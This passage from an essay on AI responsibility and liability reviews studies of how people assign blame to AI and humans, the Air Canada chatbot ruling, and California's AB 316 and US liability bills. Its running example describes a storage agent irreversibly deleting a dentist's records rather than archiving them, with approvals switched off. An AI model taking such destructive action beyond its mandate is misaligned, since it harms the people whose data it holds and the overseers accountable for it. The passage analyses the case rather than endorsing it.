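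The second experiment, with 520 participants, combined the same three arrangements with systems that either satisfied or violated the tracking and tracing conditions. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system violated the conditions. These effects were statistically clear but not large, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, once the effects of the other factors were set aside. There was no significant difference in how responsible participants thought the AI system was, or the nurse, who was closest to the patient.

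*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 274 participants oversaw a simulated autonomous drone. Narrowing their options for intervening didn't change how responsible they thought the AI or its developer was. So people don't seem to divide up a fixed amount of responsibility, which would mean giving the machine more whenever the human could do less.

The triage system made a classification, whereas the storage agent chose a means to an end. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines cases closer to the storage agent's. It found that people see whoever chose and carried out the harmful means, human or AI, as more of a cause than whoever set the goal. In one story, an AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to do it by hacking into banks. The average causal rating was 92 for the person and 25 for the AI.

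If this holds for the deleted records, many people would see the agent as the main cause, since the manager asked only for savings. That view could help a company avoid blame, and it might even be right about why the agent deleted the records rather than archiving them.

### Liability without an answer about control

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

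The California Senate Judiciary Committee tells this story in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of a bill to rule out such arguments. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such an argument, but wanted to block it in advance. The bill took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

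Two business groups had feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault, but the final text explicitly allows it. In California, then, the storage company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent deleted the records on its own, even if in some sense it did. But the company could argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, or that the developer was more at fault. The dentist would still have to prove her case, and a court that compared the parties' faults might well ask why the agent deleted the records rather than archiving them, and why nothing stopped it.

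The SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) on the news site Transformer. As of 4 December 2026, it was only a discussion draft. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The European Union, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, although *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with AI agents.

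A rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft holds the developer responsible even when other people's actions explain more of the harm. If it covered the dentist's loss, the developer might have to pay even though the manager chose the accounts and the storage company had turned off approvals. There can be good reasons for such a rule unrelated to who was in control. For example, the developer may be the only one who can retrain the model. DeBardeleben points out that liability gives an organization a reason to prevent harm, but affects the AI system only through what the organization then does to it. A developer that expects to pay for deleted records has a reason to change how it scores deletion, whether or not its old scoring explains what happened to the dentist's records.
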